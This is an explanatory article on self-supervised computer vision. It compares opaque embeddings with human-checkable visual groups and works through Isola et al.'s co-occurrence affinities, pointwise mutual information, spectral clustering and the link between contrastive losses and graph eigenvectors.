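# Interpretable visual groups and opaque feature vectors: can self-supervised learning yield structure that people can check?

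## Embeddings, groups and the question between them

In computer vision, a representation is the form in which a program stores the information it extracts from an image. Most current systems use an embedding, also called a feature vector, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers that a neural network computes for an image or part of one. Another kind of representation is a group, a set of visual items that a model puts together, such as regions of a photo, frames of a film or whole photos. People can look at the members of a group and judge whether they belong together, but they can't read an embedding directly. A program can learn either kind of representation from unlabelled images.

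In an example set of ten photos, photos 1 to 3 show beaches, one at noon, one at sunset and one crowded with umbrellas. Photo 4 shows a dog running along a beach. Photos 5 to 7 show city streets by day, at night and in the rain, and photo 8 shows a dog on a pavement. Photo 9 shows a dog sleeping on a sofa, and photo 10 is a close-up of a dog's face.

### From pixels to embeddings

A computer stores a photo as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of these numbers. They specify the picture completely but are a poor guide to its content, since photos of the same beach at noon and at sunset differ at almost every pixel. A neural network is a function that takes these pixel values and returns an embedding. Its output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.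 Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on some task.

Many of today's image networks are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches. An image of H by W pixels has N = HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 by 224 pixel photo with 16-pixel patches has 196. The network multiplies the 768 raw numbers in each of these patches by a learned matrix and adds a code for the patch's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, which update each vector using information from all the others. The layers also process one extra vector, which belongs to no patch and whose final state serves as the embedding of the whole image. The 224-pixel photo therefore yields 197 embeddings, one for each patch and one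 for the whole image. Each embedding has 768, 1,024 or 1,280 numbers, depending on which of the paper's three model sizes is used.

### Training without labels

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their networks mainly on labelled images, up to 303 million of them. In self-supervised learning, the network trains without labels, on a task whose answers come from the data itself. The task is useful only because the network must learn regularities in the images to solve it. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe this as learning from the natural co-occurrences of patterns in images. Two such tasks account for most of the models discussed below.

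The first is to match altered copies of a photo, and *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) presents a basic version of this task. A program makes two altered copies of each of the ten photos, for instance by cropping them and shifting their colours. For each of the twenty copies, the network has to produce an embedding close to that of its partner and far from those of the other eighteen. The program has the right answers because it made the copies. The task counts the noon beach and the sunset beach as a mismatch, so if their embeddings end up close together, that is a by-product of what the network learned in order to match the copies.

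The second task is to fill in hidden patches. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches at random, 147 out of 196, and trained a network to reconstruct the missing pixels. The error is the average squared difference between reconstructed and true pixel values, over the hidden patches only. The high proportion matters because images are repetitive, and a network could fill in a single missing patch of sky by copying the blue from neighbouring patches. To measure this effect, He and colleagues used a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a chosen property from a finished network's embeddings. As they hid more of the image, the probe's accuracy at naming a photo's category rose from 54.6% to 73.5%, then fell when too little of the image remained.

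Five kinds of model recur in the research on visual groups:

- **MAE**, the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues, learns from hidden patches alone.
- **DINOv2**, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) presented in the paper *DINOv2*, combines both tasks on 142 million images: a "student" network has to match the output of a slowly updated "teacher" copy of itself, on different crops of the same image and on patches hidden from the student.
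- **DINOv3** follows the same recipe at a larger scale, with a main training set of 1,689 million images and embeddings of 4,096 numbers against 1,536 in the largest DINOv2.
- **CLIP**, by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learns to tell which caption goes with which image, from 400 million pairs collected on the internet.
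- **Supervised vision transformers**, trained on labelled categories, serve as the comparison.

CLIP does not fit neatly in this list. Radford and colleagues note that researchers have described methods of this type as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Siméoni and colleagues call CLIP weakly supervised, which seems the better description here because people wrote the captions it was trained on. Those captions already name categories such as beaches and dogs, so CLIP cannot show what a model can learn from images alone.

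### Why an embedding is hard to read

DINOv3 turns photo 1 into a list of 4,096 numbers, which might begin 0.31, −1.20, 0.07. None of these numbers has a unit or a name. A program can compute that photo 1's list is closer to photo 2's than to photo 6's. This is useful for searching a photo collection, but nobody can tell from the distance how photos 1 and 2 are alike, because subject, lighting and camera angle all affect that single number.

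Individual numbers in an embedding can be hard to interpret. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with (1, 0) for a beach photo and (0, 1) for a street photo. The first number then looks like a beach detector and the second like a street detector. Rotating all the embeddings by 45 degrees changes the beach photo's to (0.71, 0.71) and the street photo's to (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is still 1.41, and every other distance and angle is unchanged too. But the second number is now the same for both photos, and the first differs only in sign. A training task that depends only on similarities between embeddings scores both versions equally, so it does not favor the readable one.

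Real networks seem to behave much like this. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit of a network, meaning one number in its list, and then did the same for random mixtures of units. In both cases the images had an evident common theme, and they concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its individual coordinates. They judged the themes by eye, which is a loose standard, but later work points the same way. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. They described the embeddings of a DINOv2 model, which have 768 numbers per patch, using a library of 32,000 recurring patterns, of which about eight are active on any one patch. The library has about forty patterns for every coordinate,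 so a coordinate can hardly have one meaning. Even with this library, Fel and colleagues say that what DINOv2 perceives "remains unknown".

The usual way around the problem is to use labels after all. Someone marks which photos show beaches and trains a probe to identify those photos from their embeddings. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contained that information. But the person chose the category, and the probe doesn't show what else the network has learned. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) point out in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* that the labels supply the categories that make the data intelligible to a human, so it remains unclear to what extent the network had learned such categories by itself.

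### The same photos as groups

Sorted by place, the ten photos form three groups: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9, 10}. This is a partition, a division in which each item belongs to exactly one group. It needs no decoding, since anyone who lays the first four photos side by side will see beaches. Anyone who thinks the running dog in photo 4 belongs with the other dogs can point to it and object. That objection leads to another sensible partition, by main subject: {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 8, 9, 10}.

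A clustering algorithm produces such groups, called clusters, automatically. One of the best known, k-means, works on embeddings. It places k centres among them, assigns every photo to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its photos, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The user chooses k. Ten photos can be divided into exactly three groups in (3¹⁰ − 3·2¹⁰ + 3)/6 = 9,330 ways, nearly all of which would make no sense to a person. Whether the clusters make sense therefore depends largely on whether the distances between embeddings reflect anything that people care about.

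A partition also loses information. It can show that photo 4 is in the dog group but not that it was nearly a beach photo, whereas the embedding could keep both facts. Groups are also easy to inspect only when there are few of them. To choose training images for DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues clustered the DINOv2 embeddings of about 17 billion Instagram images at five levels, from 200 million clusters at the finest to 25,000 at the coarsest. A person can check any one of those clusters but could not look through them all.

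Isola, Zoran and colleagues (2015) contrasted embeddings with groups early on, in *Learning Visual Groups from Co-occurrences in Space and Time*. They observed that most work on learning without labels aims for a vector space whose features need not be interpretable, because they serve as input to another model. They wanted "more explicit structure", in the form of groups that are meaningful in themselves. They trained a network to predict whether two items occur close together in space or time, and used its predictions to group the items. They treated an object as a group of patches, a movie scene as a group of frames, and a kind of place, such as a coast, as a group of photos. Their network also computes feature vectors to make its predictions, so the two approaches differ more in their final output than in their methods.

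### Statistics of the world or human construct?

An older question lay behind this choice of output. Isola and colleagues began their paper by asking whether "objects" follow from the statistics of the environment or are a subjective construct peculiar to humans. They set out to test the first possibility. They reasoned that the physical world is orderly and neighbouring points usually belong to the same thing, so a learner that tracks what appears next to what might discover objects without supervision. The groups it finds should then look familiar to people, whereas if objects are a human construct, familiar groups should appear only with human input, such as labels or captions.

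The first possibility has a long history in the study of perception. In *Unsupervised Learning*, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow (1989) asked what use the brain can make of the mass of sensory information that arrives without reward or punishment. Part of the answer was the "suspicious coincidence", which Sejnowski (2021) traces to a 1985 chapter in *Horace Barlow*. Independent features should rarely appear together, so if two features often do, something in the world probably connects them. For example, if a tenth of all views contain sand and a tenth contain surf, chance alone would put both in one view in a hundred. A rate of eight in a hundred suggests that sand and surf are parts of a larger thing, a beach.

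Experiments on statistical learning then showed that people pick up regularities of this kind. Krogh, Vlach and Johnson (2013) review the main results in *Statistical Learning Across Development*. After hearing an unbroken stream of artificial speech, eight-month-old infants could tell syllables that reliably followed one another from syllables that did not. Adults who passively watched arrangements of twelve abstract shapes learned which shapes always appeared in pairs. Newborns about 38 hours old detected the pattern in a sequence of four shapes, but not in a sequence of six. It is less certain whether such learned pairs amount to objects. *Statistically defined visual chunks engage object-based attention* reports that human attention treats them in some ways as it treats objects, but the evidence is correlational, and the paper leaves open how much infants rely on learned cues and how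 much on innate ones.

Current networks can be tested more directly, and the results so far are mixed. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to decide from two patch embeddings whether the patches lie on the same object. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on a DINOv2 model, which learns without labels, and 84.2% on a supervised one, so a network evidently doesn't need labels to encode this information. But the probe reached only 76.3% on MAE, which also learns without labels. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) adds that the signal is mostly local, weakening as the patches get further apart until only a part that follows the object's class remains.

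Models may need language to learn some visual groups. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a pattern inside CLIP that activates for cartoon collisions, crashed planes and photographs of car accidents. In DINOv2, the same pictures activated various low-level patterns, such as one for crumpled metal, and no single pattern covered them all. The paper suggests that CLIP's training on captions explains the difference. This is one example, and the two models were also trained on different images, but it fits the idea that "accident" is a human category in a way that "beach" may not be.

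Training without labels does not remove all human influence. People choose what to photograph, and Oquab and colleagues filled the DINOv2 training set with web images that resembled those in existing collections, including ImageNet, whose categories people had chosen. These choices give a model some help in finding groups such as dogs.

Three questions remain. The first is whether a model can learn groups without labels, and whether people would recognise those groups as they would the four beach photos, {1, 2, 3, 4}. The second is whether people can check such a group, meaning that several people working independently would agree on what belongs in it. The third is whether their agreement shows what the model does. Someone who approves the four photos sees a beach in each, but the model may have grouped them because each has a pale strip along the bottom edge.

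## Learning groups from what occurs together

A camera records where each part of a photo lies, and often when and where someone took it, but not which parts belong to the same dog. Isola and colleagues built their method around this difference. They define C as 1 if two items, A and B, are near each other in space or time, and 0 otherwise. Q is 1 if A and B belong to the same semantic entity, such as one object, one film scene or one kind of place, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to predict Q, but a network can learn Q directly only if people first outline objects or sort photos by hand, whereas C can be computed from the data without this labeling.

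They therefore trained networks to predict C and used the predictions as a proxy for Q. In photo 4, which shows a dog running along a beach, the proxy is usually right because most pairs of neighbouring patches show only dog or only sand. It fails predictably for pairs such as a patch of the dog's leg and the patch of sand beside it, which have C = 1 and Q = 0, and for patches of its nose and its tail, which have C = 0 and Q = 1. How closely C tracks Q has to be measured, so they tested each network on both.

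### Training a network on pairs

The network has two branches with the same parameters, one that turns A into a feature vector and one that does the same for B. The last layers combine the two vectors into a single score f. The logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts this score into a probability that C = 1. The networks were small convolutional networks, an older design than the vision transformer, with four or five layers of adjustable parameters.

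For each kind of item, Isola and colleagues trained a network on N = 500,000 pairs, half of them nearby and half not. Training minimises the logistic loss:

E = −(1/N) Σ [Cᵢ log σ(fᵢ) + (1 − Cᵢ) log(1 − σ(fᵢ))]

If the output for a pair is 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, when the pair is nearby and −log 0.2, or 1.61, when it is not. Over many similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when the output equals the proportion that are nearby. So if eight in ten are nearby, the best output is 0.8.

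The network receives A and B in a fixed order, and swapping them can change its output slightly. The affinity is therefore the average over both orders:

w(A,B) = [P(C=1 | A,B) + P(C=1 | B,A)] / 2

### What the affinity measures

This affinity is closely related to Barlow's suspicious coincidence. Suppose that patches of kind A, say wet sand, make up 2% of all patches and patches of kind B, say sea foam, make up 5%. A pair of patches picked at random is then wet sand and foam with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Suppose also that among nearby pairs the rate is 0.004. The ratio of the two rates is

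r = P(A,B | C=1) / (P(A) P(B)) = 0.004 / 0.001 = 4

A training set with 250,000 pairs of each type would contain about 1,000 nearby pairs of sand and foam and about 250 random ones. Of these 1,250 pairs, 80% are nearby, so the best output is 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same result in general:

w = ½ P(A,B | C=1) / [½ P(A,B | C=1) + ½ P(A) P(B)] = r / (1 + r)

Two kinds of patch that occur together as often as expected by chance have r = 1 and w = 0.5. Sand and surf, which appeared together eight times as often as expected by chance in the earlier example, would have w = 8/9, or about 0.89.

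The logarithm of r is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of A and B, a standard measure of association that linguists also apply to words. Since w/(1 − w) = r, the logarithm of the network's odds equals the PMI. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), co-written by Isola, extends this to any mixture of pairs by showing that the log-odds equal the PMI plus log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of nearby pairs in training. The extra term is zero when p is one half. If only a tenth of the training pairs were nearby, the best output for sand and foam would fall from 0.8 to 0.31, but the ranking of pairs would stay the same.

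The derivation requires two conditions, which Isola explains in his doctoral thesis, *The Discovery of Perceptual Structure from Visual Co-occurrences in Space and Time* (2015). First, the items in a random pair must be independent, which is easy to arrange by picking them separately. Second, one item alone must give no information about C. If C meant "both patches come from the bottom half of the photo", a single patch of blue sky would be enough to rule it out. Adjacency avoids this problem because every patch has neighbours, but patches at the edge of a photo have fewer, so the condition holds only approximately there.

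The thesis equates the logarithm of w with the PMI plus a constant, which would make w proportional to r. The paper says only that w rises whenever r does. With balanced training pairs, the paper's description is correct, because w levels off as r grows. Doubling r from 19 to 38 raises w only from 0.95 to 0.97.

Dividing by P(A)P(B) matters because some patches are common everywhere. Two patches of plain sky often occur side by side, but they also often occur in random pairs. To test the effect of this division, Isola built an explicit statistical model of how often each combination of patches occurs. The model was fitted to 100,000 pairs of neighbouring grey patches, each 8 by 8 pixels, and tested on pairs from photos outside the training set. PMI strongly indicated whether two patches lay on the same object, whereas the raw rate at which they occurred side by side gave no useful indication.

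Such an explicit model becomes impractical for larger inputs. A grey patch of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 dimensions, and a colour patch of 17 by 17 has up to 867. Predicting C avoids modelling them all. On the small grey patches, where both approaches are possible, the network's outputs and the model's PMI had a rank correlation of 0.68, so the network learned something similar to PMI but not identical.

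### From affinities to groups

An affinity concerns only two items, so Isola and colleagues built a graph to find groups. Each point in the graph is an item, and each link between points has a strength. For objects, they cut a photo into overlapping patches of 17 by 17 pixels, starting a new one every 8 pixels. A photo of 500 by 375 pixels gives 61 × 45 = 2,745 patches. They linked two patches if their centres were between 17 and 33 pixels apart, so a patch in the middle of the photo has 44 links. They put a circular mask on each patch so that no two linked patches shared any pixels. Otherwise, the network could match two patches by the pixels they had in common.

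The strength of each link is its affinity raised to the power of 20. A link with an affinity of 0.8 has a strength of about 0.012, and one with an affinity of 0.95 has a strength of about 0.36, so the second link is 31 times as strong although its affinity is only 1.2 times as high. A link has at least half of the maximum strength only if its affinity is at least 0.966, which means that the two patches occur together at least 28 times as often as chance predicts.

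The next step is spectral clustering, which divides a graph using all its links at once. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains it as follows. Let W be the table of link strengths, and let D be a table whose diagonal holds the total strength of each point's links and which is zero elsewhere. The matrix L = D − W is the graph's Laplacian. If every point i receives a number fᵢ, then

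fᵀLf = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

This sum is small when strongly linked points have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L are the assignments of length one that make the sum as small as possible, each at right angles to those before it, and each eigenvalue is the sum for its eigenvector. The first eigenvector gives every point the same number, so its eigenvalue is zero. It contains no information about groups, so the useful eigenvectors start with the second.

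In an example graph of four patches, patches 1 and 2 show sand, and patches 3 and 4 show the dog. The affinity is 0.95 within each pair and 0.8 between sand and dog. The second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the sand from the dog. With the affinities raised to the power of 20, its eigenvalue is 0.046, and the next eigenvector, which splits one of the pairs, has an eigenvalue of 0.74. Without the power of 20, the eigenvalues would be 3.2 and 3.5, so separating the sand from the dog would fit the graph only slightly better than splitting the sand in two.

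Isola and colleagues kept eigenvectors 2 to 16 and divided each by the square root of its eigenvalue. (They describe these as the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, whereas von Luxburg counts from the smallest. Researchers call several related matrices the Laplacian, and some of these matrices reverse the order.) Each patch then has 15 numbers, one from each eigenvector. These numbers are in effect a small embedding, and k-means uses them to group the patches.

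The right number of groups differs from photo to photo, so the method runs k-means for every k from 5 to 16, several times each from random starting points. One run at each k already gives 126 groups. The method then removes near-duplicates and orders the rest so that groups from different values of k come first. For objects, it returns a long list of overlapping candidates rather than one partition of the photo.

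### How well nearness predicts sameness

Isola and colleagues tested the affinities before they tested any groups, using average precision, which scores a ranking. A program sorts the test pairs from highest to lowest affinity. At each true match, it computes the share of matches among the pairs up to and including that one, then averages these shares. If four pairs are ranked match, non-match, match, non-match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of matches, which is 0.5 when half the pairs are matches.

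They compared the network with four simple similarity measures that require no training. Three use colour: the pixel values, the average colour, and a colour histogram, which records how much of each colour an image contains. The fourth, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), summarises the directions of the edges in an image.

| Affinity | Patches: C | Patches: Q | Frames: C | Frames: Q | Photos: C | Photos: Q |
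|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on C | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| HOG | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Colour histogram | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Average colour | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Pixel colours | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

**Patches.** The patches came from Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photos in which people have outlined the objects. Nearby pairs were adjacent patches without overlap, and the other pairs came from random places across the whole collection. Q was 1 if the centres of both patches lay on the same outlined object. The test of Q used only nearby pairs, so a network could not succeed merely by predicting C. The network trained on C, which needs no labels, scored 0.80. An identical network trained on Q itself, with the outlines as labels, scored 0.85.

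The colour histogram also scored 0.80, which makes that comparison less impressive. It was nearly as good at predicting C, with 0.95 against 0.96. The choice of random pairs probably explains much of this. Two patches picked at random from the whole collection almost always come from different photos, with different lighting and colours, whereas neighbours come from the same photo. Comparing colours is therefore nearly enough to solve the training task, so a network can do well on it without learning much else.

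The film frames came from 96 popular films, half for training and half for testing. Two frames counted as nearby if they were between 3 and 10 seconds apart, and Q was 1 if they belonged to the same DVD chapter. In a test where half the pairs were matches, the network scored 0.67 on Q, slightly above the colour histogram's 0.64. An earlier version of the experiment, in Isola's thesis, used only seven films, and the colour histogram scored slightly higher than the network on both C and Q. DVD chapters are a crude standard because one chapter often contains several scenes, so some of the network's errors may be reasonable divisions.

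**Photos.** The network learned from tourist photos of five cities. Two photos counted as nearby if people had taken them within 11 metres of each other, excluding pairs with identical locations. On three other cities, the network predicted C with a modest score of 0.70, perhaps because two tourists at the same spot may point their cameras in opposite directions. The test of Q used a separate collection, LabelMe Outdoors, whose photos fall into eight categories such as coast, highway and tall building. The network scored 0.79, far above the colour histogram's 0.62.

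On this last test, the paper's text describes HOG as matching the network, but its table puts HOG at 0.75, which is 0.04 behind. The same sentence appears in the thesis, where it is correct because both scored 0.76. Most likely, Isola and colleagues improved the network and updated the table but left the old sentence in place. If so, the table is right, and HOG, a hand-designed summary of edge directions, did almost as well as a network trained on half a million pairs.

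However, no single simple measure did well everywhere. The colour histogram was good on patches and poor on photos, while HOG was good on photos and poor on patches. The network equalled or beat the best simple measure in all six columns, without anyone specifying which cue it should use. The paper rightly emphasises this result, which is the strongest in the table.

### Objects, scenes and places

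Isola and colleagues tested the groups in each domain. For objects, the method had to produce "object proposals", a limited number of candidate regions that together should cover every object in a photo. The standard score, average best overlap, takes the proposal that best fits each labelled object and divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. The comparison included seven other methods, several of which had learned from labelled objects. The new method performed comparably to these supervised methods for up to about 100 proposals per photo. It took about four seconds per photo on a 2015 laptop.

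This score is generous in that it counts only the best proposal for each object, which can't be identified without the human outline. A person looking through all 100 proposals for a photo would also see fragments of objects and objects merged with their background, and the method does not identify which proposals are good. The published examples include some failures, such as a photo in which the best proposals had an average overlap of only 0.16 with the labelled objects.

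For films, they linked all frames within ten seconds of each other, applied spectral clustering, and compared the group boundaries with the DVD chapter boundaries. Grouping by the network's affinities recovered more of the chapter boundaries, with fewer false alarms, than most of the simple measures did, but the colour histogram performed about as well. In *The Two Towers*, the method divided the film more finely than the chapters do, often where the scene changes within a chapter.

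For places, they linked every photo in LabelMe Outdoors to every other and divided the photos into eight clusters. Purity was 59%, meaning that about six in ten photos belonged to the most common category in their cluster. If all eight categories were the same size, putting every photo into one cluster would give 12.5%. The thesis reported 51% for the earlier network. The clusters clearly reflect the categories, but a person checking one would find many photos that don't fit. A similar error rate in the beach group {1, 2, 3, 4} would mean that one or two of its photos showed streets.

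Labels also had a small role in the films and places tests. The results of spectral clustering depend strongly on the scaling of the affinities, and for these two tests Isola and colleagues chose the scale that gave each measure its best result. This makes the comparison between measures fair, but the scores are upper limits on what someone without labels could expect. That person would also have to guess that eight was a sensible number of clusters.

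### Which cues the networks used

A test against labels shows whether two patches that the network groups tend to lie on the same object, but not what the network responded to. To find out, Isola and colleagues took many pairs of nearby patches, altered only one patch in each pair in a controlled way, and measured how the network's average output changed.

| Change to B | Patches | Frames | Photos |
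|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.550 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0.818 | 0.794 | 0.488 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 0.818 | 0.772 | 0.499 |
| Flipped left to right | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.546 |
| Colour removed | 0.382 | 0.264 | 0.520 |
| Darkened by half | 0.523 | 0.608 | 0.516 |

For patches, turning B on its side made almost no difference, so the network's output barely depended on whether stripes or edges in the two patches ran the same way. Removing B's colour reduced the average output from 0.819 to 0.382, which is below the chance level of 0.5. The network therefore rated a patch and a grey version of its neighbour as less likely to be close together than two patches picked at random. The frame network depended on colour even more.

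The photo network behaved differently. Its output barely exceeded 0.5 even for unaltered pairs, in line with its modest score on C. The output fell more when B was rotated or upside down than when B was grey, and flipping B left to right hardly changed it. This suggests that the network responds to the vertical layout of a scene, with sky above and ground below, which a mirror image preserves. When Isola and colleagues plotted the photos by affinity, day and night views of waterfronts ended up close together. Photos 1 and 2, which show beaches at noon and at sunset, are a similar pair.

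The colour test removed colour only from B, so the network had to compare a coloured patch with a grey one, which is unusual in real photos. The result shows that the network needed the colours to agree, but not how well it would group patches in an entirely black-and-white photo. Still, together with the tie between the network and the colour histogram, the result makes colour the most likely basis for much of the patch grouping.

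A person who inspects a group of patches covering a brown dog on pale sand will call it a dog and approve it. But the network may have grouped the patches by colour, which gives the same result here because the brown stops at the dog's outline. Grouping by colour would split a dog with a black back and a white belly in two, and the person could not have predicted this from the group they approved.

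The same shortcut appeared in later work on self-supervised learning. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* reports that different crops of one photo have such a similar range of colours that colour histograms alone are enough to tell photos apart. When the copies were altered in only one way, such as by cropping, the networks could match them almost perfectly but still learned poor embeddings. To prevent this, the colours of the copies were distorted at random. As the distortion increased from an eighth of the standard strength to the full strength, a probe's accuracy at naming the category of a photo rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Isola and colleagues did not distort colours during training, and doing so might have forced their patch network to rely on texture and shape.

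### What this means for objects and statistics

The experiments were meant to test the idea that objects follow from the statistics of the environment, and they support a limited version of it. Nearness in space carries information about which patches belong to the same object, and a network can extract that information without labels. Colour cannot fully explain the results, because Isola's explicit model used grey patches and its PMI values still predicted whether two patches lay on the same object.

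*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a different kind of support by applying the same measure, PMI, to colours. The experiment counted how often pixel colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photos, over 300,000 samples. It treated the colours as labels, with no built-in similarity, and arranged them in three dimensions so that colours with a high PMI lay close together. The arrangement roughly matched a standard colour space designed to reflect how different colours look to people. So co-occurrence alone can recover at least one human sense of similarity, although colours are a much simpler case than whole objects.

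There is weaker evidence that a learner discovers objects as people understand them. The patch network did no better than a colour histogram at telling which neighbouring patches belonged to the same object, and it compared only small patches a short distance apart. Isola doubted that even the patch-based method had learned a regularity such as faces appearing near hands, which requires looking at a larger neighbourhood.

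The groups depend on several choices that people made, including the size of the neighbourhood. Isola points out that PMI always compares a local context with a wider one, and that both affect the result. A neighbourhood of a few pixels reveals the boundaries between individual leaves, while larger patches and distances merge the leaves. If the wider context is a single photo of a zebra, black occurs next to white far more often than chance predicts, so PMI groups the stripes into one animal. If it is thousands of photos, dark and light pixels usually belong to different things, so the same calculation separates them.

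Human choices also shaped the films, because crews light and colour a scene to look uniform. This may be one reason colour is such a good guide to scenes. The paper compared the groups with existing labels (outlines, chapters and place categories). A program can count agreements with these labels, but the paper includes no study in which people judged whether the members of a group belonged together.

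## How groups and embeddings are related mathematically

Isola and colleagues took 15 numbers per patch from the eigenvectors of a graph, then used k-means to group the patches by those numbers. Their groups therefore came from an embedding. Under certain conditions, a network that learns to match altered copies of photos also computes the eigenvectors of a graph, and its embedding is what spectral clustering produces just before it forms groups.

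### A graph of altered images

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proved a result of this kind. Researchers call an alteration such as a crop or a colour shift an augmentation, and the proof concerns an "augmentation graph". Each point in this graph is an altered image, and the graph includes every altered image that could come from any photo. The weight of a link is the probability that two altered images come from the same original:

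w(x, x′) = average over photos p of P(x | p) × P(x′ | p)

Here P(x | p) is the probability that altering photo p gives image x. If a program picks a photo at random and makes two altered copies of it, w(x, x′) is the probability that the first copy is x and the second is x′. All the weights therefore add up to 1. The weight between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog is almost zero, because hardly any photo could yield both.

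A small example has two photos, the beach at noon (photo 1) and the street by day (photo 5), and four possible altered images, a, b, c and d. Altering the beach photo gives a or b with probability 0.4736 each, and c or d with probability 0.0264 each. For the street photo, these probabilities are swapped. The weight between a and b is then (0.4736² + 0.0264²)/2 = 0.1125, and the weight between a and c is 0.4736 × 0.0264 = 0.0125. Multiplying every weight by 8 gives 0.9 within each pair (a and b, or c and d) and 0.1 between images from different pairs. Each image also has a weight of 0.9 with itself, since two alterations of a photo can produce the same image.

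### From the training loss to eigenvectors

HaoChen and colleagues trained networks with a "spectral contrastive loss":

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

In this formula, f(x) is the embedding of image x, the dot product f(x)·f(x⁺) multiplies the matching numbers of two embeddings and adds the results, and E is an average. The images x and x⁺ are altered copies of one photo, while x and x⁻ are altered copies picked independently. The first term favours large dot products for copies of the same photo, and the second favours dot products near zero for random pairs.

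Let w(x) be the total weight of all the links of x, and let s be the dot product of the embeddings of x and x′. The pair's contribution to the loss, −2w(x, x′)s + w(x)w(x′)s², is lowest when s = w(x, x′)/(w(x)w(x′)). This is the ratio r from the previous section, which measures how many times more often two items occur together than chance predicts. The dot product therefore approximates r itself, whereas the 2015 affinity was r/(1 + r).

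An embedding with k numbers usually cannot match r for every pair, so training has to find the best compromise. Let Ā be the normalised adjacency matrix, a table with the entry w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) for each pair of images. Let F be a table with one row per image, containing √w(x) times its embedding. Multiplying out the squares shows that

‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² = L(f) + constant

where the left side is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of Ā and FFᵀ. Minimising the loss therefore means factorising Ā as well as k columns allow. A classical theorem gives the solution: the columns of F are the k eigenvectors of Ā with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation of the whole table. Spectral clustering uses the same eigenvectors. The normalised Laplacian is the identity matrix minus Ā, so its smallest eigenvalues correspond to the largest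 ones of Ā.

In the four-image example, Ā has entries of 0.45 within each pair and 0.05 across pairs. Each row sums to 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1, so (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying Ā by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8), so (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8, and its signs separate the two pairs. The other two eigenvalues are zero.

With k = 2, the embedding is (1, 0.894) for a and b, and (1, −0.894) for c and d. The dot products are 1.8 within a pair and 0.2 across pairs, exactly the values of r. The loss is −1.64, compared with −1 for an embedding that gives every image the single number 1. K-means only has to separate two distinct points to obtain the groups.

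### The theorem for SimCLR

Few people train networks with the spectral contrastive loss. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering on Similarity Graph*, proved a related theorem for a standard method, SimCLR, which *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* introduced. For a copy q with partner p₁ among N candidates, the SimCLR loss is

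−log [exp(q·p₁/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·pᵢ/τ)]

where q and pᵢ now stand for embeddings of length one, and the temperature τ is a number that the experimenter sets. With twenty copies of ten photos, each copy has nineteen candidates, so a network that finds them all equally similar has a loss of log 19, or 2.94.

For embeddings of length one, the dot product is 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance between them. The numerator therefore adds d²/2τ to the loss for each pair of partners. Summed over all pairs, this is the quantity that spectral clustering makes small. Tan and colleagues show that SimCLR is equivalent to minimising

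tr(ZᵀL(π)Z) + log R(Z)

Z is the table of embeddings, π contains the probability that each image becomes the partner of each other image, and L(π) is the Laplacian of the graph that π defines. The first term is the sum of the weighted squared distances between embeddings. The second term comes from the denominators and pushes embeddings apart so they don't all end up at the same point.

The theorem assumes a finite number of images, embeddings of length one and a π that is the same in both directions. It also assumes that the network compares every image with all the others, but SimCLR compares images only within batches, for example of 4,096.

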